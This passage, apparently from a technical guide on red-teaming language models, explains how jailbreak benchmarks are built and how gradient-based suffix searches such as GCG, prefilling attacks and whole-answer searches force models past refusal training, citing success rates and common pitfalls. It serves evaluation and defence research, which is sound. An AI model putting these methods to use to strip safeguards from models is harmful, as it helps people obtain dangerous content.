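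Zhang and colleagues assessed their sets by the average success rate, by how well they separate models, and by diversity. They measured separation as the share of model pairs whose margins of error don't overlap. One measure of diversity was coverage, the share of the original 200 requests that the set still represents. The results depended on how they selected the prompts:

| Set | Average success rate | Model pairs separated | Original requests covered |
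|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
| Prompts that worked on the most models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

The set with the highest success rate was slightly worse than the plain requests at distinguishing between models, and it lost more than a fifth of the original topics. When nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the models' scores barely differ. The third set would be better for ranking models, despite its lower success rate.

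To test whether new attack prompts would change the ranking, Zhang and colleagues built a second set that shared none with the first. The two rankings of ten models had a correlation of 0.82, so they disagreed on the order of 4 of the 45 possible pairs. This is reassuring, but the 200 underlying requests stayed the same. A model trained to refuse them could therefore keep its advantage, and any requests that didn't belong in HarmBench remained in the second set.

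### A checklist for choosing a set

- Name the policy, with its date, that the requests should break. Have at least two people independently mark each request as a clear violation, borderline or allowed, and report the clear violations separately.
- Send every request without an attack first. If a model answers one that clearly breaks the policy, count that against the model. If it answers one that the policy allows, remove the request.
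- Group requests that have the same purpose and give each group the same weight. If you use a subset, publish the exact list.
- Add versions in other words, in other languages and spread over several messages. Include harmless requests that contain the same trigger words.
- Confirm that a capable model without refusal training can answer each request. Note which ones a web search or a much weaker model could also answer.
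- Keep some requests private, and make sure that none of them is a near-twin of a published one.
- When you renew the set, replace some of the underlying requests as well as the attack prompts. Run the older models on the new set too, because a change in the score may only mean that the new set is easier or harder.

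## Searching for a prompt that forces the target output

Once a tester has chosen the requests, a program has to find prompts that make the model comply. Random prompts nearly always fail, and a refusal doesn't show what to change, so the program needs a score that shows which failed prompts came closer to success. White-box searches usually compute this score from the probability the model assigns to the target output.

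### The loss

The standard score is called the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target output, given the prompt. For a target made of three tokens, t₁, t₂ and t₃, this is

loss = −log p(t₁ | prompt) − log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) − log p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂)

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss falls as the target becomes more likely and would reach zero if the target were certain.

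Suppose that the target is "Whisk two eggs", the start of a pancake recipe, and that each word is one token. After a first prompt, the model gives "Whisk" a probability of 0.02. With "Whisk" in place it gives "two" 0.5, and with "Whisk two" in place it gives "eggs" 0.8. The program then changes one token of the prompt, and all three probabilities rise:

| | "Whisk" | "two" | "eggs" | Whole target | Loss |
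|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 4.83 |
| Second prompt | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.342 | 1.07 |

A model that samples its answers will usually produce something other than the target after either prompt. But the target is 43 times as likely after the second, so the search keeps that prompt and continues from there. The logarithm also turns a product into a sum, which shows how much each word contributes. "Whisk" alone accounts for 3.91 of the first prompt's 4.83, so most of the improvement has to come from making that first word more likely.

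At temperature zero, the model prints the target only if each target token is the most likely one at that point. A loss below 0.69 guarantees this, because the whole target is then more than 50% likely, and so is every token in it. Above 0.69, the result depends on how likely the alternative tokens are. The second prompt works at temperature zero if no other first word has a probability above 0.4.

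Some programs report the average loss per token instead of the sum, which would turn 4.83 into 1.61. Losses from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention and similar targets.

### How GCG lowers the loss

A suffix of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, allows about 640,000 ways to swap a single token. Computing the exact loss for every one of them, again and again, would take far too long. GCG uses the gradient to decide which swaps are worth checking. In the version that Zou and colleagues ran in 2023, each step went like this:

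1. The program runs the model on the request, the current suffix and the target. It computes the gradient, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would change the loss.
2. For each of the 20 positions, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each one to get the exact loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest exact loss and starts again from the new suffix.

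The third step is necessary because the gradient's estimates are often wrong for individual tokens. The estimates only need to be accurate enough to get enough good swaps onto the shortlist. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced the exact gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute, and kept the rest of GCG the same. On HarmBench, the success rates on three models changed by at most two percentage points, from 5% to 4%, 49% to 51% and 17% to 19%.

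GCG is "greedy" because it takes the best swap available at each iteration, without planning ahead. In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 candidates replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss doesn't fall at every iteration. Because the third step involves a random choice, two runs on the same request can end with different suffixes, and one may work while the other fails.

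The same procedure can search for one suffix that works on many requests. The program adds up their losses and makes the swap that lowers the total most. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The total can also include losses from several models, as long as the models divide text into the same tokens.

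### The results from 2023

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, the best of the earlier methods they tried. The two are nearly identical. AutoPrompt chooses one position in the suffix at each step and tries new tokens only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. Both had 20 tokens to change, 500 steps, and 512 exact losses per step. These are the success rates from the paper's results table:

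| Task | Vicuna 7B, GCG | Vicuna 7B, AutoPrompt | Llama 2 7B, GCG | Llama 2 7B, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Behaviours, with a separate suffix for each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix for 25 behaviours | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| The same suffix on 100 unseen behaviours | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

When the target was an exact string, changing how the program picks its candidates raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 3% to 57% with the same amount of computation.

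The two middle rows for Llama 2 look odd. GCG succeeded on 56% of behaviours when it searched for a suffix for each one separately, but a single suffix that it found for 25 behaviours together worked on 84% of behaviours not used in that search. Such a suffix would also have counted as a success in the separate searches, so working suffixes probably existed for many of the behaviours on which those searches failed. The experiments may not have used the same behaviours, and the joint search needed more computation at each step, but even so, the 56% is not a reliable measure of how often Llama 2 can resist.

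### Using a suffix on another model

GCG needs the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can run it on a closed model. What an outsider can do is find a suffix on an open model and try it on the closed one, which researchers call transfer. Zou and colleagues searched on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and then sent 388 requests with the resulting suffixes to commercial models. They also counted how often at least one of four suffixes worked:

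| Model | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 1.8% | 2.1% |

People often quote the second column without saying that it allows several attempts. The paper's text also gives slightly different figures from its table, such as 53.6% for GPT-4. PaLM 2 had a harder test than the GPT and Claude models, because the researchers checked eight of its answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied.

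Suffixes transferred less well to closed models after a long search. In the first half of a 500-step run, the loss on the open models dropped quickly and success on the closed models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on the closed models began to fall. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign that the search was overfitting the suffix to peculiarities of the open models that other models don't share. The suffix with the lowest loss is therefore not necessarily the best one to test on other models.

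They also suggested that the GPT models may have done so badly because they shared weaknesses with Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a broader version of this idea on 20 open models. They gave each pair of models 10,000 harmless prompts and counted the two as similar if largely the same prompts were close together in both models' internal representations.

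Angell and colleagues then sent every model the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 methods to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten answers to each. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Making models more similar increased transfer between them, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer. Most of the 33 methods are not searches like GCG, so the result is about jailbreaks in general.

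In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times on each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests for four small open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They also measured each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the activity further away from refusal were more likely to work on other requests, and requests that triggered less activity in the refusal direction to begin with were easier to attack. How similar two requests were in meaning made little difference to whether a suffix transferred between them.

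Some suffixes that GCG found for one request failed on that request but worked on others, so even an unsuccessful search can produce a working attack. Suffixes found on a Llama 3.2 model, which was hard to attack, also worked better on an easier Qwen model than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. A low transfer rate can therefore result from the choice of source model as well as from the target's resistance.

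Recent models resist transferred suffixes much better than GPT-3.5 does. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that transferred GCG prompts, given a single try, succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 27% on Llama 3, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. I-GCG, a later variant, succeeded less often than GCG on every model in the comparison. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), suffixes found on a Mistral model never worked on the Gemma models, the largest of which was Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

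These low rates are good evidence that a model resists one low-effort attack, copying a suffix from an open model, but much weaker evidence that it resists attacks developed directly against it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied prompt injection against AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails for a user. Text that GCG found on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. But TAP, a method in which one language model writes and revises attacks while querying the target directly, succeeded in about 5% of attempts on GPT-5.

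### Larger and newer models

Several researchers have found GCG less effective on larger models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked three open models using AdvBench's behaviours and a set of coding requests, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Parameters | AdvBench | Coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
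| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues think a larger model's loss is harder to minimise because it has more places where a step-by-step search can get stuck. Their experiment can't separate this from other explanations. The three models come from three companies with different safety training, and GPT-OSS also writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the coding requests, the two smaller models have nearly the same results. The search was also small, with 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 exact losses per request, compared with the 256,000 that Zou and colleagues used.

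Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) provide a cleaner comparison in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked chat models from a single family, Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The smallest model refused just over half of the requests before the attack, so the researchers counted only requests that each model had initially refused. Every increase in size made the model harder to attack.

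They also ran GCG on models without safety training, which they had trained to classify text, and found that larger models were not always harder to fool. When the task was to tell whether a film review was positive, GCG fooled the smallest model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But when the task was to spot spam, one model was easier to fool than another about a fiftieth of its size. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger chat models are more robust because they learn more from each example in their safety training. If so, a large model with poor safety training may be no harder to attack than a small one.

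The success rate also rose smoothly as the attack used more computation. When a model of a certain size seems to resist GCG, a longer search might well have succeeded.

The latest results are consistent with a decline but have similar problems. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that a faster variant of GCG became less successful as models got larger within the Gemma 3 family. Ciosek and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on models from three different years:

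| Model | Released | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2023 | 17% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2024 | 49% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2025 | 5% | 0% |

Qwen3 was clearly the hardest of the three to break quickly. But each search had only 25 steps, a twentieth of the usual number, because the researchers wanted to compare the speed of two methods. The short search also produced a low success rate on Llama 2, which GCG had broken far more often in 2023. Some of Llama 2's 17% wasn't due to the search, since a suffix of random tokens "succeeded" on 8% of the same requests.

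In another recent experiment, models scored low for harmfulness without refusing. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a search for one suffix to use on many requests. The paper reports that the suffix made Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters agree to help and then talk about Marvel characters or fitness tips. Their answers scored 0.05 and 0.03 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.28 for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The two larger models look safer on this measure because the suffix made them change the subject.

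### Why a failed search doesn't prove robustness

Carlini and colleagues used puzzles they had built to show that a search can fail even when a working prompt exists. With its usual settings, GCG checks 256,000 suffixes out of about 10^90 possible. The gradient makes this far better than checking a random sample, but a failed search doesn't rule out a working suffix among those GCG didn't check.

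Checking more of them takes a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model on a piece of text) for each request, from 512 candidates at each of 500 steps. It also needs 500 backward passes to compute the gradients. A test with 100 requests therefore takes more than 25 million forward passes, and each pass takes more computation on a larger model. Tan and colleagues say they chose a small search to keep the computation feasible. When testers limit the search for this reason, they can end up using the weakest searches on the largest models, which makes size look more protective than it is.

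Mistakes in the code are harder to notice than a short search. Llama 2 begins every answer with a token that stands for a space, which disappears when the program converts the tokens to text. If the tester leaves this token out of the target, the target still looks correct on the screen and there is no error message. But the search then has to stop the model from producing a token it almost always produces before it can make any progress on the words. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests both ways. After 250 steps, it had succeeded on 91% with the space token in the right place and 63% without it.

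Even sensible choices can change the result considerably. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, in six ways that a careful researcher might have chosen. The first row below is their standard set-up, and each of the others changes one thing:

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat format recommended by Meta, the model's developer | 77% |
| Default chat format from a popular software library | 85% |
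| Less strict filter for impossible token sequences | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With only 100 requests, chance could explain some of the smaller differences, but not a fall of 30 points. A tester who forgot the system prompt would have reported that the model resisted more than half of the attacks, although three out of four succeeded in the standard set-up. All six rates count a request as broken if any prompt tried during the search worked, so testing only the final prompt would give lower figures.

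Some mistakes raise the success rate instead. GCG works with tokens, but an attacker has to type text. If a search ends with the tokens "pan" and "cake" next to each other, the tokenizer may turn the typed word "pancake" into a single token, and the model then receives a different prompt from the one that worked. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used versions of GCG, including HarmBench's, don't filter out all such sequences. Some versions also let the search use control tokens, which no user can type.

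The choice of target can make one model look more resistant than another. Nearly all of HarmBench's targets start with "Sure, here", which some models seldom say. Beyer and colleagues gave various models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured the loss of an answer that started this way. The loss varied widely and was extremely high for several models with extra safety training, probably because that training had used similar openings. A search for "Sure, here" has to reduce the loss much more on these models, even if they would readily comply in other words.

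R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to withstand GCG, is an example of this effect. It resisted other searches that aim for the usual openings fairly well, but did worse against PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewording the request and relies much less on a fixed opening.

Finally, the search may work badly on a particular model. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, the same GCG settings and target opening gave an average loss of 0.053 on a Mistral model and 1.926 on a Llama 3.1 model, which correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 15%. If the attack fails on Llama, the search may only have needed more time. Hofer and colleagues had a similar problem with agents. On a small Qwen3 model, GCG succeeded 24% of the time, while TAP, which doesn't use the model's weights, succeeded 45% of the time. They attribute the gap to GCG's unstable progress when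 computation is limited.

Search methods also keep improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new search programs that got past an open safety filter from OpenAI on up to 80% of test requests, while the best of 33 existing methods reached 48% with the same amount of computation. Testing the filter with all 33 existing methods would therefore have overestimated its strength.

### What to check before reporting a low rate

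A low success rate needs more checking than a high one, because a tester can confirm a success by reading the answer, but refusals can come from either a robust model or a broken search. The most useful check is to run the same code on the same model with a harmless target, such as a sentence about the weather. If the search can't force that either, its failure on harmful requests is weak evidence that the model is robust. The check is more informative when the tester knows that a solution exists, as in the puzzles by Carlini and colleagues. A search that passes could still be too weak to test harmful requests, because refusal training may make harmful targets harder to reach.

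The other checks look for the particular faults described above:

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Attack an older model for which others have published results, using their settings | The success rate is far below theirs |
| Plot the loss for each request | It is still falling at the last step, or is much higher than on other models |
| Compare the target with a real answer from the model, token by token | One has a space or control token that the other lacks |
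| Compare the chat format, system prompt and numerical precision with the developer's instructions | They differ, and nobody has measured the effect |
| Turn each final prompt into text, then back into tokens | The tokens change |
| Measure the loss of the target opening on a harmless request | It is high even though the model answers the request |
| Repeat the search from several random starts | Different requests succeed each time |
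| Try the suffixes from failed searches on other requests | Some of them work |
| Run a different kind of attack that doesn't need a fixed opening | It succeeds much more often |

If the loss is low but the model still refuses, more steps probably won't help. The tester should first look for a misplaced token, then read some answers to see whether the model gives the forced opening and then refuses. If the loss is high and still falling, the tester should either continue the search or report that it stopped early.

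If GCG succeeds on 4 of 100 requests and the search passes these checks, the tester can report that GCG, with 512 candidates per step, 500 steps and three random starts, broke the model on 4% of the requests. It would be wrong to report that the model resists 96% of attacks, because the test used only one kind of attack. The report should also give the exact targets, the chat format and the system prompt, so that someone with a better search can run it on the same model and see whether the success rate is still 4%.

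## When the forced opening does not lead to a harmful answer

A search can force its target opening and still fail to get a harmful answer. The loss measures only how likely the opening is, and after "Sure, here is" the model may refuse, make a joke or stop. A tester who counts forced openings as successes will therefore overstate how easily the model can be made to produce harmful answers. The model may also give a harmful answer that begins some other way, which the loss does not measure, so searching for a single stock opening may understate the risk.

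### What the opening leaves out

An ideal search for a pancake recipe would maximise the total probability of all the answers that contain one. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write this goal and prefix forcing as two losses, in which every probability p depends on the prompt:

whole-answer loss = −log Σ p(answer), summed over every answer that complies

opening loss = −log p(opening)

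No program can compute the first loss in practice, because there are far too many complying answers to list. The second is easy to compute, but the probability of the opening is itself a sum, over everything that could come next:

p(opening) = Σ p(opening + continuation), summed over every possible continuation

Some of these continuations give the recipe. Others refuse after all, or describe a cushion in the shape of a pancake. The search can lower its loss by making any of them more likely. Suppose that it has to choose between two prompts:

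| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock opening, then a recipe | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Stock opening, then no recipe | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Another opening, then a recipe | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Another opening, then no recipe | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| **Probability of the stock opening** | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| **Opening loss** | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| **Probability of a recipe** | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| **Whole-answer loss** | 2.81 | 0.43 |

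Prefix forcing ranks prompt A far above prompt B, although prompt B is more than ten times as likely to produce a recipe. The opening is a good proxy for a harmful answer only if the model usually goes on to give one after agreeing to help, and whether it does varies by model.

### 800 attacks labelled by hand

Zhu and colleagues checked this on four open models from 2023 and 2024. They chose 50 highly harmful requests from AdvBench, ran GCG with the usual opening, and labelled the 800 answers by hand. An attack succeeded only if the model agreed to help and its answer was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each of the four models.

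Some of the failures were plain refusals. In others, which the researchers called "incomplete", the model gave the opening and then stopped or added a disclaimer. The rest were "unfaithful": the answer looked compliant but didn't fulfill the request. In one case, the model gave gardening tips in response to a request about planting a bomb.

The mix of failures differed greatly between models. In the main experiment, which used the same 50 requests, a judge model sorted the answers like this:

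| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 13% | 72% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 13% | 46% | 22% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17% | 48% | 17% | 18% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 11% | 4% | 17% | 68% |

Llama 2 and Gemma 2 have almost the same success rate for different reasons. The search usually failed to stop Llama 2 from refusing. It nearly always stopped Gemma 2 from refusing, but the answers were useless.

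Among the hand-labelled attacks, those with a lower loss led to fewer refusals, as expected. But incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common, and over 80% of the attacks still failed. Lengthening the suffix had a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues doubled it from 20 tokens to 40, success on Llama 2 rose from 13% to 26% because the model refused less often, but success on the three newer models hardly changed. When they let GCG write the entire prompt instead of only a suffix, Gemma 2 refused less than 1% of the time but complied only 7% of the time.

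These success rates are far below the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG on Llama 2 in 2023. Zou and colleagues counted any attempt to comply as a success, however poor, so they may have included some answers that Zhu and colleagues would have called unfaithful. But a stricter criterion can't explain the 72% of attacks that ended in refusal. Zhu and colleagues' choice of highly harmful requests probably made their test harder. They also labelled the answers themselves while proposing a replacement for the stock opening, so a second set of labels from people with no stake in the result would be useful.

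### Prefilling as a diagnostic

The search could still have been at fault, so Zhu and colleagues removed it from the experiment by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Prefilling the stock opening makes the loss effectively zero, which is the best any search could achieve. The direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate wasn't much higher than GCG's because so many answers were incomplete or unfaithful.

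Prefilling is a cheap way to find out why an attack failed. It takes only a few answers per request, far less computation than a full GCG run. A tester can compare the two results:

| The search forces the opening | The model complies when the opening is prefilled | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Usually | The search is too weak, or the opening is hard to force on this model |
| Usually | Rarely | The opening is a poor stand-in, so a longer search will not help much |
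| Rarely | Rarely | Both, or the model resists well; only a test with a different target can tell |

Zhu and colleagues found that success with a prefilled opening correlated with success after a full search, which gives the comparison some support. Prefilling requires control over how the answer begins. Anyone with the model's weights has this control, and in 2024 Anthropic also offered it to users of Claude's API.

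Prefilling is also an attack method. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that it worked consistently on all the major open-weight models of the time, although some large reasoning models resisted generic openings. So a model that resists one prefilled opening may still comply with a different one.

### Safety training that acts mainly on the first words

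Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. If safety training affected every part of an answer equally, forcing an opening would achieve little.

Qi and colleagues began by showing that a model can appear much safer just by opening with a refusal. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful requests, and an early Gemma model to 85%. When the researchers prefilled each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2% and 1%. Models learn in pretraining that text starting with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely. The safety-trained versions of both models started with a stock refusal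 more than 96% of the time.

Qi and colleagues then compared each model's next-token probabilities before and after safety training, token by token, on harmful answers that another model had written. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Suppose that before safety training, a model starts a recipe with "Whisk" with probability 0.5 and, once it has started that way, completes it with probability 0.8. The chance of getting this recipe is 0.4. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the chance falls to 0.0008, and the model will look very safe in a test with direct requests. But anyone who can make it start with "Whisk" will still get the recipe with probability 0.8.

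Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't start with half a recipe and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once nearly all of its answers to harmful requests begin with a refusal, training rarely penalizes it for continuing a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to a more general tendency of language models to stay consistent with what they have already written. If that is right, the weakness extends beyond attacks on the opening.

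When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained Llama 2 went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57% of the time. These results are compatible with the high failure rates that Zhu and colleagues found with prefilling. Qi and colleagues used the beginning of a real harmful answer, which soon gets to the substance, while a stock opening is only a statement that an answer will follow. The two teams also used different requests and different standards for success, so their percentages aren't comparable.

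The best evidence for the theory comes from an attempt to fix the problem. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. These were the attack success rates:

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42% | 3% |
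| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57% | 5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 66% | 19% |
| GCG, the 330 requests used for prefilling | 37% | 18% |

The training was aimed at harmful beginnings, but it also made GCG much less effective, as the theory predicts. Some of that gain may instead come from ordinary refusals with no harmful start, which the training used about half of the time. GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests.

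Developers may since have adopted similar training, which Zhu and colleagues suspect is why Gemma 2 and the newer Llama models often gave the stock opening and then stopped complying. Researchers are still looking for ways to make the effect last further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples nearly tripled, compared with a standard method, the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100. It also made three models more resistant to prefilling.

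Models with shallow training still seem to detect harm in what they are writing. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), models' internal activity separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers went on. The signal was strong only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally introduce an answer, so a model may detect the harm without acting on it. Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer, may not be much better at changing course. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that, in open models of moderate size, a classifier could largely predict from the very start of the reasoning whether the model would refuse.

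### Suffixes that do more than force the opening

Adversarial suffixes can do more than make a model begin with a compliant opening. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to find 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests with a small Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters). Even when they prefilled a compliant opening, many of the suffixes raised the success rate well above that of a meaningless string of exclamation marks.

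They then traced how a suffix affects the answer. A language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention, and the researchers could block individual paths. The most important path led from the suffix to the few formatting tokens that the chat program places between the user's message and the answer. Blocking this path stopped nearly all of the attacks that had worked. When the opening was prefilled, it stopped more than 60% of them for most suffixes.

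Successful suffixes dominated the model's internal state at that point, leaving the harmful request with almost no influence on it. This may be why the model did not react to the request, although the detailed analysis covers only one small model.

The search rewarded suffixes only for forcing the opening, so this extra effect was a by-product. Two suffixes that force the opening equally well can therefore have very different success rates. If a model given a plain request and a prefilled opening still refuses, a suffix might get it to continue, so the prefilled success rate isn't an upper bound on an attack's success rate.

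### When a stock opening hides a weakness

A stock opening that begins with "Sure" can also make a model look safer than it is, because some models, such as Llama 3, rarely start an answer that way. Zhu and colleagues found that openings better suited to the model and the request sharply raised GCG's success rate on all four models they tested. The low rates with the stock opening were therefore partly due to its wording.

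The problem is worse when a defence has trained the model to avoid the opening that the test uses. A model trained never to say "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes" might still answer "To make pancakes, start with the flour", but the test would miss this because it searches only for the first wording.

This kind of leakage may explain part of the success of R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to withstand GCG. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench's requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8% for the smallest Llama 2 model. R2D2 improved less over the model it started from against some other attacks, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that such training may need to include several different attacks.

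R2D2's weakness against PAIR, which relies much less on a fixed opening, has two possible explanations. R2D2 may have learned to avoid the openings that GCG targets, or it may have learned to resist nonsense suffixes but not ordinary language like PAIR's. Beyer and colleagues point out that R2D2 resists AutoDAN relatively well. This gives the first explanation some support, because AutoDAN targets the same openings as GCG but produces more readable text. Nobody has shown how much of the drop to 5.9% comes from the openings alone. A tester could find out by repeating the GCG search with an opening that the developer hadn't used in training and that is equally natural for the model.

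Publishing a better list of openings would help only until developers train on it, as Zhu and colleagues suggest they should. Testers need to keep some openings private, just as they need to keep some requests private.

### Searching for whole answers

Another solution is to stop aiming for an opening at all. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, had a judge model give each answer a score between 0 and 1 for harmfulness. They then searched for the prompt with the highest expected score:

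expected score = Σ p(answer) × score(answer), summed over every possible answer

With a perfect judge, the expected scores in the pancake example would be 0.06 for prompt A and 0.65 for prompt B, so the search would choose B.

The search can't sum over every possible answer, so it estimates the sum from a few. At each step, the model answers the current prompt and the judge scores the answers. The search then changes the prompt to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The rule for this change comes from REINFORCE, a 1992 reinforcement learning method. Prefix forcing is a special case in which the search uses only the stock opening and always gives it the maximum score.

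Geisler and colleagues added this objective to GCG and tested it on 200 of HarmBench's requests:

| Model | Stock opening | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2 billion parameters | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7 billion | 86% | 95% |

Both searches ran for the same number of steps, but each step of the whole-answer search took between 2 and 11 times as long as a step of ordinary GCG. To allow for this, Geisler and colleagues gave GCG ten times as many steps on two of the models. On Llama 3, the whole-answer search still did better at most running times.

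In individual attacks, the likelihood of the stock opening did not reliably indicate whether the answer would be harmful. In one attack on Gemma, ordinary GCG made the opening more than 60% likely, but the model followed it with a harmless, almost mocking answer. In a whole-answer attack on Llama 3, the model's most likely answer became harmful at step 17, and the stock opening then became less likely again. Some models refused in their first sentences and then gave the answer anyway. A test that checked only the opening would have counted those responses as refusals.

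The whole-answer search did especially well against circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. GCG with the stock opening succeeded on only 2% of requests to a version of Llama 3 with this defence, while the whole-answer search succeeded on 23%. Beyer and colleagues had found that this model was extremely unlikely to use the stock opening even for a harmless request, so the 2% is a poor measure of whether the defence works.

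### Learning to please the judge

A whole-answer search optimises the judge's score, so if the judge wrongly gives high marks to answers that only sound harmful, the search will find prompts that produce them. In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the search and scored the final answers, so this problem would not show up in the success rates.

A second set of experiments can. Geisler and colleagues also added their objective to projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that works with blends of tokens and converts them back into real ones. Here one judge guided the search and another scored the results. These are the success rates according to each judge, for answers of up to 128 tokens:

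| Model | Stock opening, first judge | Stock opening, second judge | Whole answer, first judge | Whole answer, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2 billion parameters | 66% | 58% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | 52% | 54% | 93% | 77% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 20% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 59% | 55% | 60% | 48% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7 billion | 84% | 80% | 97% | 90% |

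The stock-opening search didn't optimize for either judge's score, so the gap between its two columns shows how much the judges normally disagree. The whole-answer search had a larger gap on every model. On the smaller Gemma, its gap was 26 points, compared with 8 for the stock-opening search. Some of the whole-answer search's apparent successes therefore probably came from exploiting the first judge.

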